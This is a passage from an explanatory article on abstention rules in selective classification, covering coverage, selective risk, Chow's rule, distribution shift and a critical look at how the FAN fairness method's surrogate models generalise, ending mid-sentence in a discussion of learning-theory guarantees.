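# Whether learned abstention rules hold up on new data and under distribution shift

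## What is an abstention rule, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

A classifier takes the description of a case, such as a scan or a loan application, and returns a label. It ordinarily labels every case, including those on which it does little better than guessing. In classification with abstention, also known as selective classification or classification with a reject option, the system gives no label on some inputs. A doctor might then order another test, or a loan officer might read the file. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) traces the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

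An abstention rule is a function that uses an input's features or the classifier's own score to determine whether the classifier answers. A learning method usually fits the rule to past cases with known labels, so the rule will almost inevitably look good on those cases. The open question is how much of that performance remains on cases not used to fit it.

### Coverage and selective risk

The usual notation comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $g$ the abstention rule: $g(x) = 1$ means that the system answers on input $x$, and $g(x) = 0$ that it withholds. (They also allow values in between, in which case the system answers with that probability.) If inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ come from a distribution $P$, the two basic quantities are

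$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}_P[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \neq Y\}\, g(X)\big]}{\phi(g)}.$$

The first is coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier answers. The second is selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs only. On a sample of $n$ labelled cases, counts take the place of expectations:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i), \qquad \hat R = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) \neq y_i\}\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}.$$

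Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases and $f$ makes errors on 100 of them. The abstention rule withholds predictions on 200 cases, including 60 of the errors. That leaves 800 cases with 40 errors, so coverage is 800/1,000 = 80% and selective risk is 40/800 = 5%, half the original error rate of 10%.

Anyone with the sample can compute the figures with hats, but not the other two, which depend on the unknown $P$. El-Yaniv and Wiener call those two unknown quantities for this reason.

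Neither selective risk nor coverage is very informative without the other. A rule that abstains on every input makes no errors, so *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk only where coverage is above zero. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets it to infinity at zero coverage, so that a rule that always abstains doesn't count as a success.

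### Chow's rule and the probabilities it needs

Chow worked out when to abstain if abstaining has a known price. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention $c$. On a given input, the best available label is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$, and that probability is also its expected cost. So the best policy is

$$g(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) < c, \qquad g(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

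The system answers only if its chance of error is below the cost of abstaining, $c$. (At an exact tie, either choice will do.) The total cost is an average over inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost for each input minimises it. With two labels and $c = 0.2$, the system says "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. With $c$ above one half, it never abstains, since the more probable label is wrong at most half the time.

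In many applications it is hard to weigh abstentions against errors, for example to say how many hours of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. Franc and colleagues therefore also treat two versions that don't require this comparison, one that maximises coverage under a ceiling on selective risk and one that minimises selective risk under a floor on coverage. They prove that the optimal strategy in all three versions is to answer when the conditional chance of error is below some threshold, possibly deciding at random for inputs exactly at the threshold.

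The difficulty is that we don't observe $P(y \mid x)$. A hospital's records contain what happened to each patient once, but not the probability that it would happen to a patient with exactly those values. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on what such records can establish on their own. Suppose that no two inputs are ever identical, as is normal with continuous measurements, and that we want an interval that contains $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ for a new case at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. If the true probability is one half for everybody, the interval's average length must be at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the sample.

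Two different worlds can produce the same data. In one, each patient's outcome is a fair coin toss. In the other, a coin toss fixed the outcome for each possible set of patient values in advance. If each set of values appears only once in a sample, we cannot tell which world the sample came from. Yet with $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule abstains on every case in the first world and on none in the second.

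Every way around this problem requires an assumption. If patients with similar values have similar risks, classical statistical methods give guarantees. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) adds that the intervals can shrink when the inputs take far fewer distinct values than the square of the sample size. For 1,000 records that square is a million, and twenty yes-or-no questions already have more than a million possible sets of answers.

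Chow's rule does not need the exact probability, which helps somewhat. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $c = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether a positive has probability 0.88 or 0.96. But in the coin-toss worlds, the data don't even determine which side of the threshold a case lies on.

Practitioners use an estimate in place of the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good estimates are hard to get, especially from deep neural networks. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) sets out the common method, which takes a confidence score (often the network's highest output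 probability), answers when the score exceeds a threshold, and uses held-out data to choose the threshold. This method doesn't need accurate probabilities, only a score that correctly ranks cases by how likely the answer is to be right.

### A list of decisions and a rule

Deciding when to abstain is easy if the true labels are known. Withholding predictions on the 100 of the hospital's 1,000 cases that $f$ got wrong gives 90% coverage and zero selective risk. But this produces only a list of decisions for those 1,000 cases, which can't be applied to a new patient. In *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) compute a more careful list by integer programming, but the computation also requires each person's true label, so they have to train a surrogate model to predict the list's decisions from the features.

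The list can be written as a valid $g$ that withholds if the input is identical to one of those 100. But on new data that repeats none of those inputs, this rule withholds nothing, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is the error rate of $f$ alone. A useful rule has to rely on patterns in the features that the errors share, but it can easily rely on patterns they share only in that sample.

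Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that an ideal abstention rule would measure how far a prediction lies from the true relation between input and label, but that this relation is unknown.

### What may or may not carry over

Anyone who installs an abstention rule relies on figures measured on the sample. Coverage determines the workload, so at 80% coverage a hospital with 1,000 cases a week needs people to handle 200 of them. Staff rely on the selective risk when they leave the other 800 unreviewed. If the cases are people from different groups, the user also relies on two fairness properties, disparity and no harm.

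Disparity is the difference between groups in a chosen rate, and Yin and colleagues work with the three standard choices:

- Demographic parity requires that the groups receive positive decisions at equal rates.
- Equal opportunity requires this only among people whose true label is positive, so that, say, creditworthy applicants from each group get loans equally often.
- Equalized odds requires in addition that people whose true label is negative receive correct negative decisions at equal rates.

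Yin and colleagues calculate these rates over everybody, including people on whom the system abstained. In their example, the original classifier accepts 30% of a group, and the abstention rule then withholds decisions on 10% of the group, all of whom the classifier would have rejected. The acceptance rate over the whole group is still 30%, but it would rise to 33% (30/90) if only answered cases were counted, even though no more people were accepted. Selective risk, by contrast, is always calculated over the answered cases.

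The no-harm constraint requires that no group's accuracy fall below the original classifier's. In Yin and colleagues' version, each group's error rate on answered cases must not exceed its error rate before abstention by more than a tolerance the user sets.

Success on one of these properties is weak evidence of success on another. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for fair classification, found that letting models abstain lowered the overall error rate but did not balance predictions between demographic groups. In one of its comparisons, methods that never abstained had the best result on five of six fairness measures.

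Each property thus has a value on the sample and a value on the distribution the rule meets in use. The property generalises to the extent that the second value stays close to the first or, for a constraint, to the extent that the constraint still holds. The two values can differ through chance or overfitting when new cases come from the same source, or because the source has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) builds changes in the source into its definitions. It treats deployment as a series of distributions and aims to keep the selective risk under a fixed ceiling on each. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) reports that most evaluations of selective classification still take the test data from the training distribution.

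### Three kinds of distribution shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening, so that laboratory values the model relies on heavily become rarer and others that were rare in its training data become common.

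In principle this is the mildest kind of shift. Chow's rule looks at one input at a time, so with the true probabilities it would remain optimal under any new mix of inputs, though its coverage and selective risk would change. A fitted rule has no such guarantee, because the new mix may consist largely of inputs for which the classifier had few similar training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, where the classifier cannot determine the right answer even for familiar inputs, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

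Label shift means that the frequencies of the labels change while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. Suppose 2% of patients with a cough have influenza in summer and 20% have it in an outbreak, and a pattern of symptoms is nine times as common among those with influenza as among those without it. In summer, a patient with that pattern has a 16% probability of influenza, so at $c = 0.2$ the right decision is to answer "no". In the outbreak, the probability rises to 69%, and the right decision is to withhold an answer. A rule fitted in summer would still answer "no" in the outbreak and would be wrong for 69% of these patients.

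Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The same clinical article gives the example of hospital occupancy models during the COVID-19 pandemic. People with milder illness stayed away and those admitted were much sicker, so the old relationship between the models' inputs and the outcome no longer held.

Real events are harder to classify. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alarm that had to be taken out of service during the same pandemic, and attributes this to the changing mix of patients, which sounds more like covariate shift. Usage of the term also varies. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes using "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome also changes.

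Some changes in a hospital's routine also cause no detectable shift in its data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found detectable shifts when one hospital changed the number of certain tests it ran, but none when two others switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the size of a shift's effect by applying a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

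### The same rule on new cases

A year later, the invented hospital applies the same classifier and abstention rule, with the same threshold, to 1,000 new cases. The classifier is now wrong on 150 of them. The rule withholds predictions on 120 cases, including 30 of those the classifier got wrong.

| | Original sample | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without abstention | 100 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |
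| Cases withheld | 200 | 120 |
| Errors among those withheld | 60 | 30 |
| Coverage | 80% | 88% |
| Selective risk | 40/800 = 5% | 120/880 = 13.6% |

The rule answers more often when the classifier is wrong more often. The definitions allow this because a fixed threshold guarantees only that the answered cases have high scores, and a classifier can give high scores to inputs it gets wrong.

Harder cases account for the smaller part of the rise in selective risk. If the rule had still withheld 200 cases and caught 60% of the errors, 60 errors would have remained among 800 answers, a selective risk of 7.5%. The rest of the rise, from 7.5% to 13.6%, comes from the rule itself, which now withholds 120 cases and catches only a fifth of the errors. Withholding 120 cases at random would have left the error rate at about 15%, not much worse than the 13.6% under the rule.

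The hospital may be slow to notice, because measuring selective risk requires labels. If the true diagnoses take months to arrive, the managers will see only that the number of withheld files has fallen from 200 to 120, and they might well be pleased. Coverage, unlike selective risk, can be measured without labels, and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) bases a method for detecting shift on that difference.

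If Chow's price for an abstention is $c$, abstaining saves money only when the error rate among the withheld cases exceeds $c$, and that rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. With $c = 0.28$, the original sample cost 40 + 0.28 × 200 = 96 with the rule and 100 without it. The new cases cost 120 + 0.28 × 120 = 153.6 with the rule and 150 without it, so at that price the hospital would now do better without the rule.

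## Can the best decisions for each training case be turned into a rule for new cases?

An abstention rule can fail on new cases, as the hospital's did, even if it comes from a list of decisions that were all correct. Yin and colleagues derive a rule from such a list in their method, FAN (Fair Abstention classifier with No harm). FAN starts from an already trained yes-or-no classifier, the baseline. Stage I computes the list from the true labels, and Stage II trains surrogate models to copy it.

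The method guarantees that disparity stays within a set limit and that no group loses accuracy. These guarantees cover the list of best decisions for the training cases, but not the surrogate models used for new applicants.

### The integer program

For each person $n$ in the training sample, let $y_n$ be the true label, $z_n$ the group and $\hat y^b_n$ the baseline's prediction. The program sets two switches per person. The first, $\omega_n$, is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it withholds. The other, $f_n$, is 1 if the system reverses the baseline's prediction (a "flip") and 0 if it keeps it. The final prediction $\hat y_n$ is therefore $1-\hat y^b_n$ after a flip and $\hat y^b_n$ otherwise. Stage I is an integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and it minimises the number of errors among the answered cases:

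$$\min_{\omega, f}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \omega_n\, \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_n \neq y_n\}.$$

The user sets three limits:

- Disparity between any two groups, under whichever definition the user picks, may not exceed $\varepsilon$.
- The system must answer for at least a share $1-\delta_z$ of each group $z$, so $\delta_z$ is a ceiling on that group's abstention rate.
- The error rate among a group's answered cases may not exceed $(1+\eta_z)e_z$, where $e_z$ is the baseline's error rate in that group. With $\eta_z = 0$ no group may do worse than before, and a negative value demands an improvement.

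Flipping is there because abstention alone often can't meet all three limits. If the baseline is fairly accurate, the no-harm limit forces the program to spend most of its few abstentions on wrong predictions, which leaves little room for reducing disparity. Yin and colleagues give an example with acceptance rates of 30% and 70% in two groups, an abstention ceiling of 10% and a disparity ceiling of 0.1. Withholding 10% of the second group, all of them people the baseline would accept, only brings its rate down to 60%. Reversing another 20% from acceptance to rejection brings it to 40%, and the limit holds. (The example ignores accuracy.)

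The program can't be used for a new applicant, because its objective and no-harm limit both depend on the true label, which isn't known yet. Yin and colleagues add that solving it at prediction time would take too long. But it took them only about 37 seconds on their largest dataset under demographic parity, so the missing label looks like the more serious obstacle.

### What the theorems cover

The paper's theorems determine when the program has a solution at all. Under demographic parity, take two groups and let $\tau$ be the share of qualified people in each, that is, people whose true label is positive. Write $\bar z$ for the group with the larger share. A solution exists if and only if, for every such pair,

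$$\delta_{\bar z} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 + \varepsilon + (1+\eta_z)e_z - (\tau_{\bar z} - \tau_z)}{1 - (1+\eta_{\bar z})e_{\bar z}}.$$

In the paper's worked example, the shares of qualified people differ by 0.3, the baseline is wrong on 10% of each group, and the no-harm tolerance is zero. For a disparity ceiling of 0.05 the formula gives

$$\delta_{\bar z} \geq 1 - \frac{1 + 0.05 + 0.1 - 0.3}{1 - 0.1} = 1 - \frac{0.85}{0.9} \approx 0.056.$$

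A direct count gives the same number and shows more clearly what the program does. Perfect predictions would leave a gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups' acceptance rates. The no-harm limit allows 10% of the answers in each group to be wrong, so the program can wrongly accept 10% of the less qualified group and wrongly reject 10% of the more qualified one, which closes 20 of the 30 points. To close more, the program withholds answers from qualified people in the more qualified group. Withholding answers from 1% of that group lowers its acceptance rate by one point, but fewer answers also mean fewer permitted errors, so the gap shrinks by only 0.9 points. Reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 therefore requires abstaining on 5/0.9, or about 5.6%, of the group. With a disparity ceiling of 0.1, the program doesn't need to abstain.

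Every step of this count requires knowing who is qualified. The count also includes everybody in the acceptance rates, so a person who gets no answer counts as not accepted. If a human reviewer later accepts these people, the gap returns. Yin and colleagues describe a variant that also counts reviewers' decisions, for training data that includes them. They also prove that, under demographic parity and equal opportunity, the program never needs to withhold an answer from anyone with a negative label, so all the people who get no answer can be qualified. An optional limit keeps abstention rates similar across groups for people with the same label, but it never lowers the error count and may raise it.

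The theorems for equal opportunity and equalized odds are simpler because a solution always exists, whatever limits the user sets, even with no abstention. The program has access to the labels, so it can flip every wrong prediction and keep every correct one. This leaves no errors in any group and no disparity in either measure, so both theorems hold even if the baseline's predictions are random.

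None of the theorems applies to the surrogates. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the gap between the surrogates and the program is "generally challenging" because the surrogates are neural networks, so they study the gap by experiment. Learning theory has bounds for some abstention rules learned directly from data, but FAN has no such bound for the rule that people would actually use.

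### Making the list learnable

The surrogates learn from examples that pair each person's features and baseline score with that person's decision on the list. One learns when to withhold and another when to flip. This works only if similar people tend to get similar decisions, which a raw solution of the program does not guarantee.

The program uses each person's group, true label and baseline prediction, and treats people who share all three as interchangeable. Suppose four qualified applicants from one group have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, the baseline accepts them all, and the optimal solution abstains on one of them. Abstaining on any of the four is equally good. The solver may well return the applicant with 0.95, and in another such set it may return the one with 0.55, so a surrogate would have no pattern to learn.

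Yin and colleagues fix this with a step called prediction adjustment. Within each combination of group, label and baseline prediction, they keep the solution's number of abstentions but assign them to the people with the lowest confidence. In the example, the applicant with 0.55 is now the one whose prediction is withheld. The totals don't change, so the adjusted list is still optimal and still meets every limit, but abstention now depends consistently on the score.

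The description of FAN leaves some details open. The main explanation gives the flips to the people with the next lowest confidence, but the pseudocode reassigns the unflipped cases first and gives the flips to the highest scores. Both also sort by the baseline's score, which rises with the predicted chance of a positive. Taken literally, this selects the surest rejections among the people the baseline rejects, not the doubtful ones. Anyone reimplementing FAN would do well to check the published code.

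To test consistency, Yin and colleagues duplicated a fifth of each dataset and compared the decisions for originals and copies. The decisions agreed at least 99% of the time. But each copy has the same label as its original, so the test doesn't cover the more serious problem of people with the same features but different labels.

Suppose 100 loan applicants are identical in every recorded feature, and 90 of them repay. The baseline accepts all 100. The program flips the decisions for the 10 who default, so its list contains no errors. The flip surrogate then receives 100 identical inputs, 90 marked "keep" and 10 marked "flip". Its most accurate option is to answer "keep" for all of them, which agrees with the list in 90% of cases but reproduces none of the improvement.

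Prediction adjustment doesn't help here, because it sorts people within a label, and the surrogates don't have the label as an input. More generally, a rule that uses only the features can improve accuracy by flipping a prediction only where the baseline is more likely to be wrong than right. If the baseline makes the best possible use of the features, no such inputs exist, and every error-correcting flip on the list depends on information that isn't available for a new case. Real networks don't use the features perfectly, so some flips are probably learnable, but a better baseline leaves fewer of them.

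In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) use a more extreme version of this example to argue for abstention. Exactly 50 of their 100 identical people have the attribute in question, so either prediction for the whole group would be wrong for half of them. They require a classifier to give identical people identical predictions, and theirs abstains on all 100. FAN's program could label all 100 correctly without abstaining, but no surrogate could reproduce those decisions.

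### How closely did the surrogates copy the list?

Yin and colleagues test FAN on three datasets that fairness researchers often use. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (37,969 training and 9,888 test cases). In Compas, it is whether a defendant will commit another crime (8,467 training and 2,206 test cases), and in Law, whether a law student will drop out within two years (12,928 training and 3,368 test cases). The groups are men and women in Adult, and are defined by race in Compas and Law. The baseline and the surrogates are small neural networks with two hidden layers.

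The paper measures how well a surrogate imitates the list by the share of training cases on which the two make the same decision, averaged over five runs. The figures below are for the abstention surrogate, in the order demographic parity / equal opportunity / equalized odds. The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the agreement a model would reach by never abstaining if the program abstains on as many cases as its ceiling allows.

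| Abstention ceiling | Never abstaining | Adult | Compas | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.2 / 93.3 / 93.6 | 90.3 / 90.3 / 95.2 | 96.1 / 91.4 / 92.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 92.2 / 89.9 / 88.5 | 82.9 / 90.3 / 91.4 | 96.1 / 95.8 / 92.1 |
| 30% | 70% | 89.9 / 87.4 / 87.4 | 80.3 / 80.0 / 82.8 | 86.5 / 86.4 / 94.8 |

Yin and colleagues see these figures as evidence that the surrogates learn the program's decisions effectively, but several of them look much less impressive beside the second column. On Compas, under demographic parity and a 10% ceiling, the surrogate agrees with the list in 90.26% of cases, 0.26 percentage points more than a model that withholds nothing. The 90% figure for that model assumes that the program withheld as many cases as it was allowed to. If it withheld fewer, a model that never abstains would agree with the list more often, and the surrogate might do worse than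 that model.

The margin may also be smaller than the noise. In the version submitted for review, Yin and colleagues list a standard deviation of 0.015 for this figure but give no unit. It is probably a fraction, which would make it 1.5 percentage points, nearly six times the margin.

Agreement also can't distinguish between very different surrogates. Take 1,000 cases of which the program withholds 100. All but the first of these invented surrogates reach the Compas figure:

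| Cases the surrogate withholds | Of these, also on the program's list | Share of the list reproduced | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 90.3% |
| 101 | 52 | 52% | 90.3% |
| 197 | 100 | 100% | 90.3% |

The third column, recall, is more informative than agreement. But a surrogate could reach full recall by abstaining on every case, so recall needs to be read alongside precision, the share of the surrogate's abstentions that are also on the list (100%, 51% and 51% in the last three rows). The paper reports neither recall nor precision.

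The surrogates do look better at higher ceilings. On Adult under demographic parity, agreement is 89.9%. If the program withheld 30% of the cases, that is 20 points above the 70% that a model could get by never abstaining. It is hard to tell whether the program withheld that many, because its objective does not penalize abstention. Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, flips can remove every error, so the solver may withhold many people or nobody and score equally well. But a trained network should rarely do worse than never abstaining, so an agreement of 87.4% on Adult suggests that the program withheld at least 12.6% of the cases there.

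The flip surrogate has a similar problem. On Compas with a 10% ceiling, it agrees with the list in 79.6% of cases under equal opportunity and 76.2% under equalized odds. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the network's limits, noting that the baseline's own training accuracy on Compas is only 72.3%. That accuracy also affects how often a model that never flips would agree with the list. If the program corrects all of the baseline's errors, by flipping them or by withholding up to 10% of the cases, such a model would agree between 72% and 82% of the time. Both reported figures are in that range, so the surrogate may have learned almost nothing about which predictions to flip.

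Even high agreement wouldn't guarantee that the surrogates meet the limits on disparity and harm. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the list on 94% of cases. If the other 6% all belong to a group that makes up a third of the sample, the surrogate treats 18% of that group differently from the program. By comparison, the disparity ceilings in the Adult experiments are 0.05 or less. Measuring disparity and harm with the surrogates making the decisions would check the limits directly.

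### From the list to new people

Yin and colleagues report results for the program and the surrogates on the Adult dataset under equal opportunity, relative to the baseline on the same data. The ranges below cover disparity ceilings up to 0.05 and abstention ceilings up to 30%. They are approximate because they come from the colour scales of the paper's plots.

| Change from the baseline | Program, training data | Surrogates, training data | Surrogates, test data |
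|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain, group 0 | 0.098 | 0.015 to 0.035 | 0 to 0.020 |
| Accuracy gain, group 1 | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.005 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Reduction in disparity | 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

For group 0, the surrogates keep between 15% and 36% of the program's gain on the training data, and at most about 20% of it on the test data. So most of the loss already occurs on the training data, because the surrogates can't reproduce the listed decisions even for the training cases.

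The baseline's accuracy shows why. The paper numbers Adult's groups inconsistently, but a gain of 0.098 can only belong to the group where the baseline gets 90.28% of training cases right, because the other group, at 98.81%, could gain at most 0.012. Adding the gains to these accuracies gives 100.0% for both groups. If the abstention limit is around 10% or higher, the program could reach a perfect score just by withholding every wrong prediction. But the gain is almost the same across the whole plotted range, which starts at zero abstention, where the program can only reach that score by looking up the labels and flipping every wrong prediction.

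Yin and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix. They call such a perfect classifier trivial and note that the flip surrogate would have to memorise its decisions. To address this, they add a constraint that the final predictions for each group, including the withheld cases, must contain at least as many errors as those of the best classifier without abstention. They prove that the program still has a solution under certain conditions on the error rate, the share of qualified people and the limits. However, the Adult results appear to come from the program without this constraint, because the constraint would rule out any accuracy gain at zero abstention.

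Group 0's accuracy on answered cases is 100% with the list, 92% to 94% with the surrogates on the same people, and 87% to 89% with the surrogates on new people, where the baseline alone gets 87%. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy improves as the abstention ceiling rises, so the best test result probably comes from a ceiling near 30%. If the surrogate withheld 30% of the group and flipped no predictions, a two-point gain means that it withheld about 41% of the baseline's errors, compared with 30% if it had withheld cases at random.

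Group 1's gain is larger on the test data than in training because the baseline does worse on new people (96.67% against 98.81%), leaving more errors to catch.

The disparity results also look better on the test data, for a similar reason. The baseline's equal-opportunity disparity on Adult is 0.05 in training and 0.20 in the test. With a ceiling of 0.05, the program would start from a classifier that already seems to meet the limit, and it can't correct for the additional 0.15 that appears only in the test data. The surrogates reduce test disparity in every reported setting, by between 0.04 and 0.18. This leaves a disparity of between about 0.02 and 0.16, and the upper end is three times the loosest ceiling in the experiment. On the training data, some settings raise disparity.

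Part of this comes from running Stage I on the same cases that trained the baseline. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on those cases than on new ones (on Adult, the baseline's error rate rises from 7.9% to 10.9%), and its mistakes on new cases may be spread differently between groups, though not always less fairly. The baseline's equal-opportunity disparity falls from 0.26 to 0.22 on Compas and from 0.11 to 0.09 on Law. Solving the program on held-out data would at least base its decisions on how the baseline behaves on unfamiliar cases. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) take that precaution in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. Their method also rejects some predictions and flips others, and they set its thresholds on separate validation data.

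The no-harm limit holds less well on Compas than on Adult. Under demographic parity, the change in test accuracy ranges from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of 1 in one group, and from a loss of about 7 points to no change in the other. In some settings, both groups lose several points. Under equal opportunity, both groups lose accuracy at every setting, by 1 to 5 points in one and up to 1.6 in the other. Yin and colleagues plot these Compas test results by group only in the review version of the paper. Results were better on Law under equal opportunity, where test accuracy rose by up to 4 points in one group and 3 in the other.

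In the review version, Yin and colleagues also test more than two groups, using five racial groups in Law and four in Compas. They report gains only when the abstention rate is "not too low", and the worst-off group lost up to about 4 points of accuracy.

### The comparison with other methods

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy "slightly decreases" in some cases and attribute this to the training of the surrogates. They still consider the imitation successful and find that FAN generally reduces disparity more than two earlier methods, with a smaller loss of accuracy. One of these, LTD (2018), adds penalties for abstention and unfairness to the training objective, which makes its abstention rate hard to control. The other, FSCS (2021), aims to equalise precision between groups, which is not one of the three fairness definitions used in the experiments.

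The published paper doesn't state whether its main comparison uses training or test data. The axes match those of the training panels in the appendix, but the review version shows test data in the main comparison. The appendix also contains test comparisons, and Yin and colleagues write that FAN does best on both accuracy and disparity in most cases. This is compatible with everything above, because a method can beat two rivals that impose no hard limits and still fail to meet its own limits.

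A brief search found no independent replication or extension of FAN and no test of it under distribution shift. O'Neill and Costello cite FAN, but they compare their classifier with a decision tree, a neural network and a method for calibrating predictions across subgroups, not with FAN. Yin and colleagues took the test cases for each task from the same dataset as the training cases, so it is still unknown how the surrogates behave when the population changes.

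## How much can be proved about an abstention rule learned together with its classifier?

No theorem limits how badly FAN's surrogates can perform on new applicants. Theorems exist for methods that choose the classifier and the abstention rule from the same sample. They assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and their guarantees depend heavily on how much label noise they allow.

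### Answering only where the sample leaves no doubt

El-Yaniv and Wiener begin with noise-free labels and assume that some function in the hypothesis class labels every input correctly. The learner discards every hypothesis that gets a training case wrong. On a new input, the rule answers only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same label.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis is a threshold that labels everything above it positive. The sample has negative cases at 0.2 and 0.4 and positive cases at 0.7 and 0.9, so any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 fits all four. These thresholds all label inputs up to 0.4 negative and inputs from 0.7 positive, so the rule abstains only between those two points. If inputs are spread evenly, coverage is 70%. A fifth case at 0.5, labelled negative, narrows the gap and raises coverage to 80%. With $m$ evenly spread cases,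 the gap is about $2/m$ on average, or 0.2% of inputs for 1,000 cases.

The rule makes no errors on new cases, because the correct function is always among the remaining hypotheses and so agrees with any unanimous answer. No other rule that is certain to make no errors can answer more often. For example, after the first four cases the true threshold could lie on either side of 0.5, so any answer at 0.5 could be wrong.

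With selective risk fixed at zero, the question is how much the rule answers. For a finite class of $|\mathcal F|$ hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample,

$$\phi(g) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|\mathcal F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

(If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces $|\mathcal F|$.) The table evaluates this bound at $\delta = 0.05$. Its last column gives the classical upper bound on the error rate of a classifier that fits the sample perfectly and never abstains.

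| Hypotheses | Training cases | Guaranteed coverage, zero errors | Error ceiling, no abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 92.8% | 0.76% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30.4% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.10% |

Making the class of hypotheses ten times larger barely changes the last column, which depends on the logarithm of their number, but it can make the coverage guarantee useless. The hypotheses that remain after training agree on every training case, so if they disagreed on a large share of inputs, it would be a strange coincidence that no training case fell there. The proof has to rule out this coincidence for every group of hypotheses that might remain. A class of 1,000 hypotheses has $2^{1000}$ such groups. The coverage guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, which grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

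A better proof could not improve this guarantee by much. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a problem in which each hypothesis marks exactly one rare input as positive. A negative case at a rare input then eliminates only one hypothesis. Until the positive input appears, the rule must withhold an answer on every rare input that hasn't appeared yet. For 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 cases, coverage is at most 87.5% with probability at least 5%. That is well above the guaranteed 30.4%, but the share withheld still grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

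For infinite hypothesis classes there may be no guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the hypotheses are straight lines and the inputs lie on two arcs in a plane, one positive and one negative, that bulge towards each other. If a new point falls between two neighbouring training points on the same arc, some line separates it from those neighbours and still labels the whole sample correctly, because the arc bulges towards the other class. The rule can therefore answer only on the training points, so its coverage is zero however large the sample.

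Straight lines are an easy class for ordinary learning because their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, is only 3. By a standard bound, a line that fits 10,000 training cases perfectly is wrong on at most 0.7% of new cases, with 95% confidence. A user who accepts that error rate can therefore have an answer for every case, but requiring certainty leaves every case unanswered.

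The two arcs are a worst case. Thresholds are an infinite class too, and they gave high coverage in the first example. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers also achieve coverage that improves as the sample grows if the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, although the bound worsens quickly as the number of features grows. The rule is practical to run for linear classifiers. It adds the new input to the sample as a positive, then as a negative, and abstains if a line (or a plane, with more features) can separate the two classes both times.

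### What one wrong label does

Suppose the true threshold in the four-point example is 0.6, and a clerk wrongly records the case at 0.4 as positive. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 now fit the sample, so the error can't be detected from the sample, and the rule answers "positive" everywhere from 0.4 upwards. Coverage rises from 70% to 80%, but every answer between 0.4 and 0.6 is wrong, so selective risk rises from zero to 25%.

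If the clerk mislabels the case at 0.2 instead, no threshold fits all four points, so the learner discards every hypothesis and the rule is undefined.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), deal with noise by discarding fewer hypotheses. They keep every hypothesis whose training error is within a margin $s$ of the lowest, and again answer only where all of those agree. The margin is

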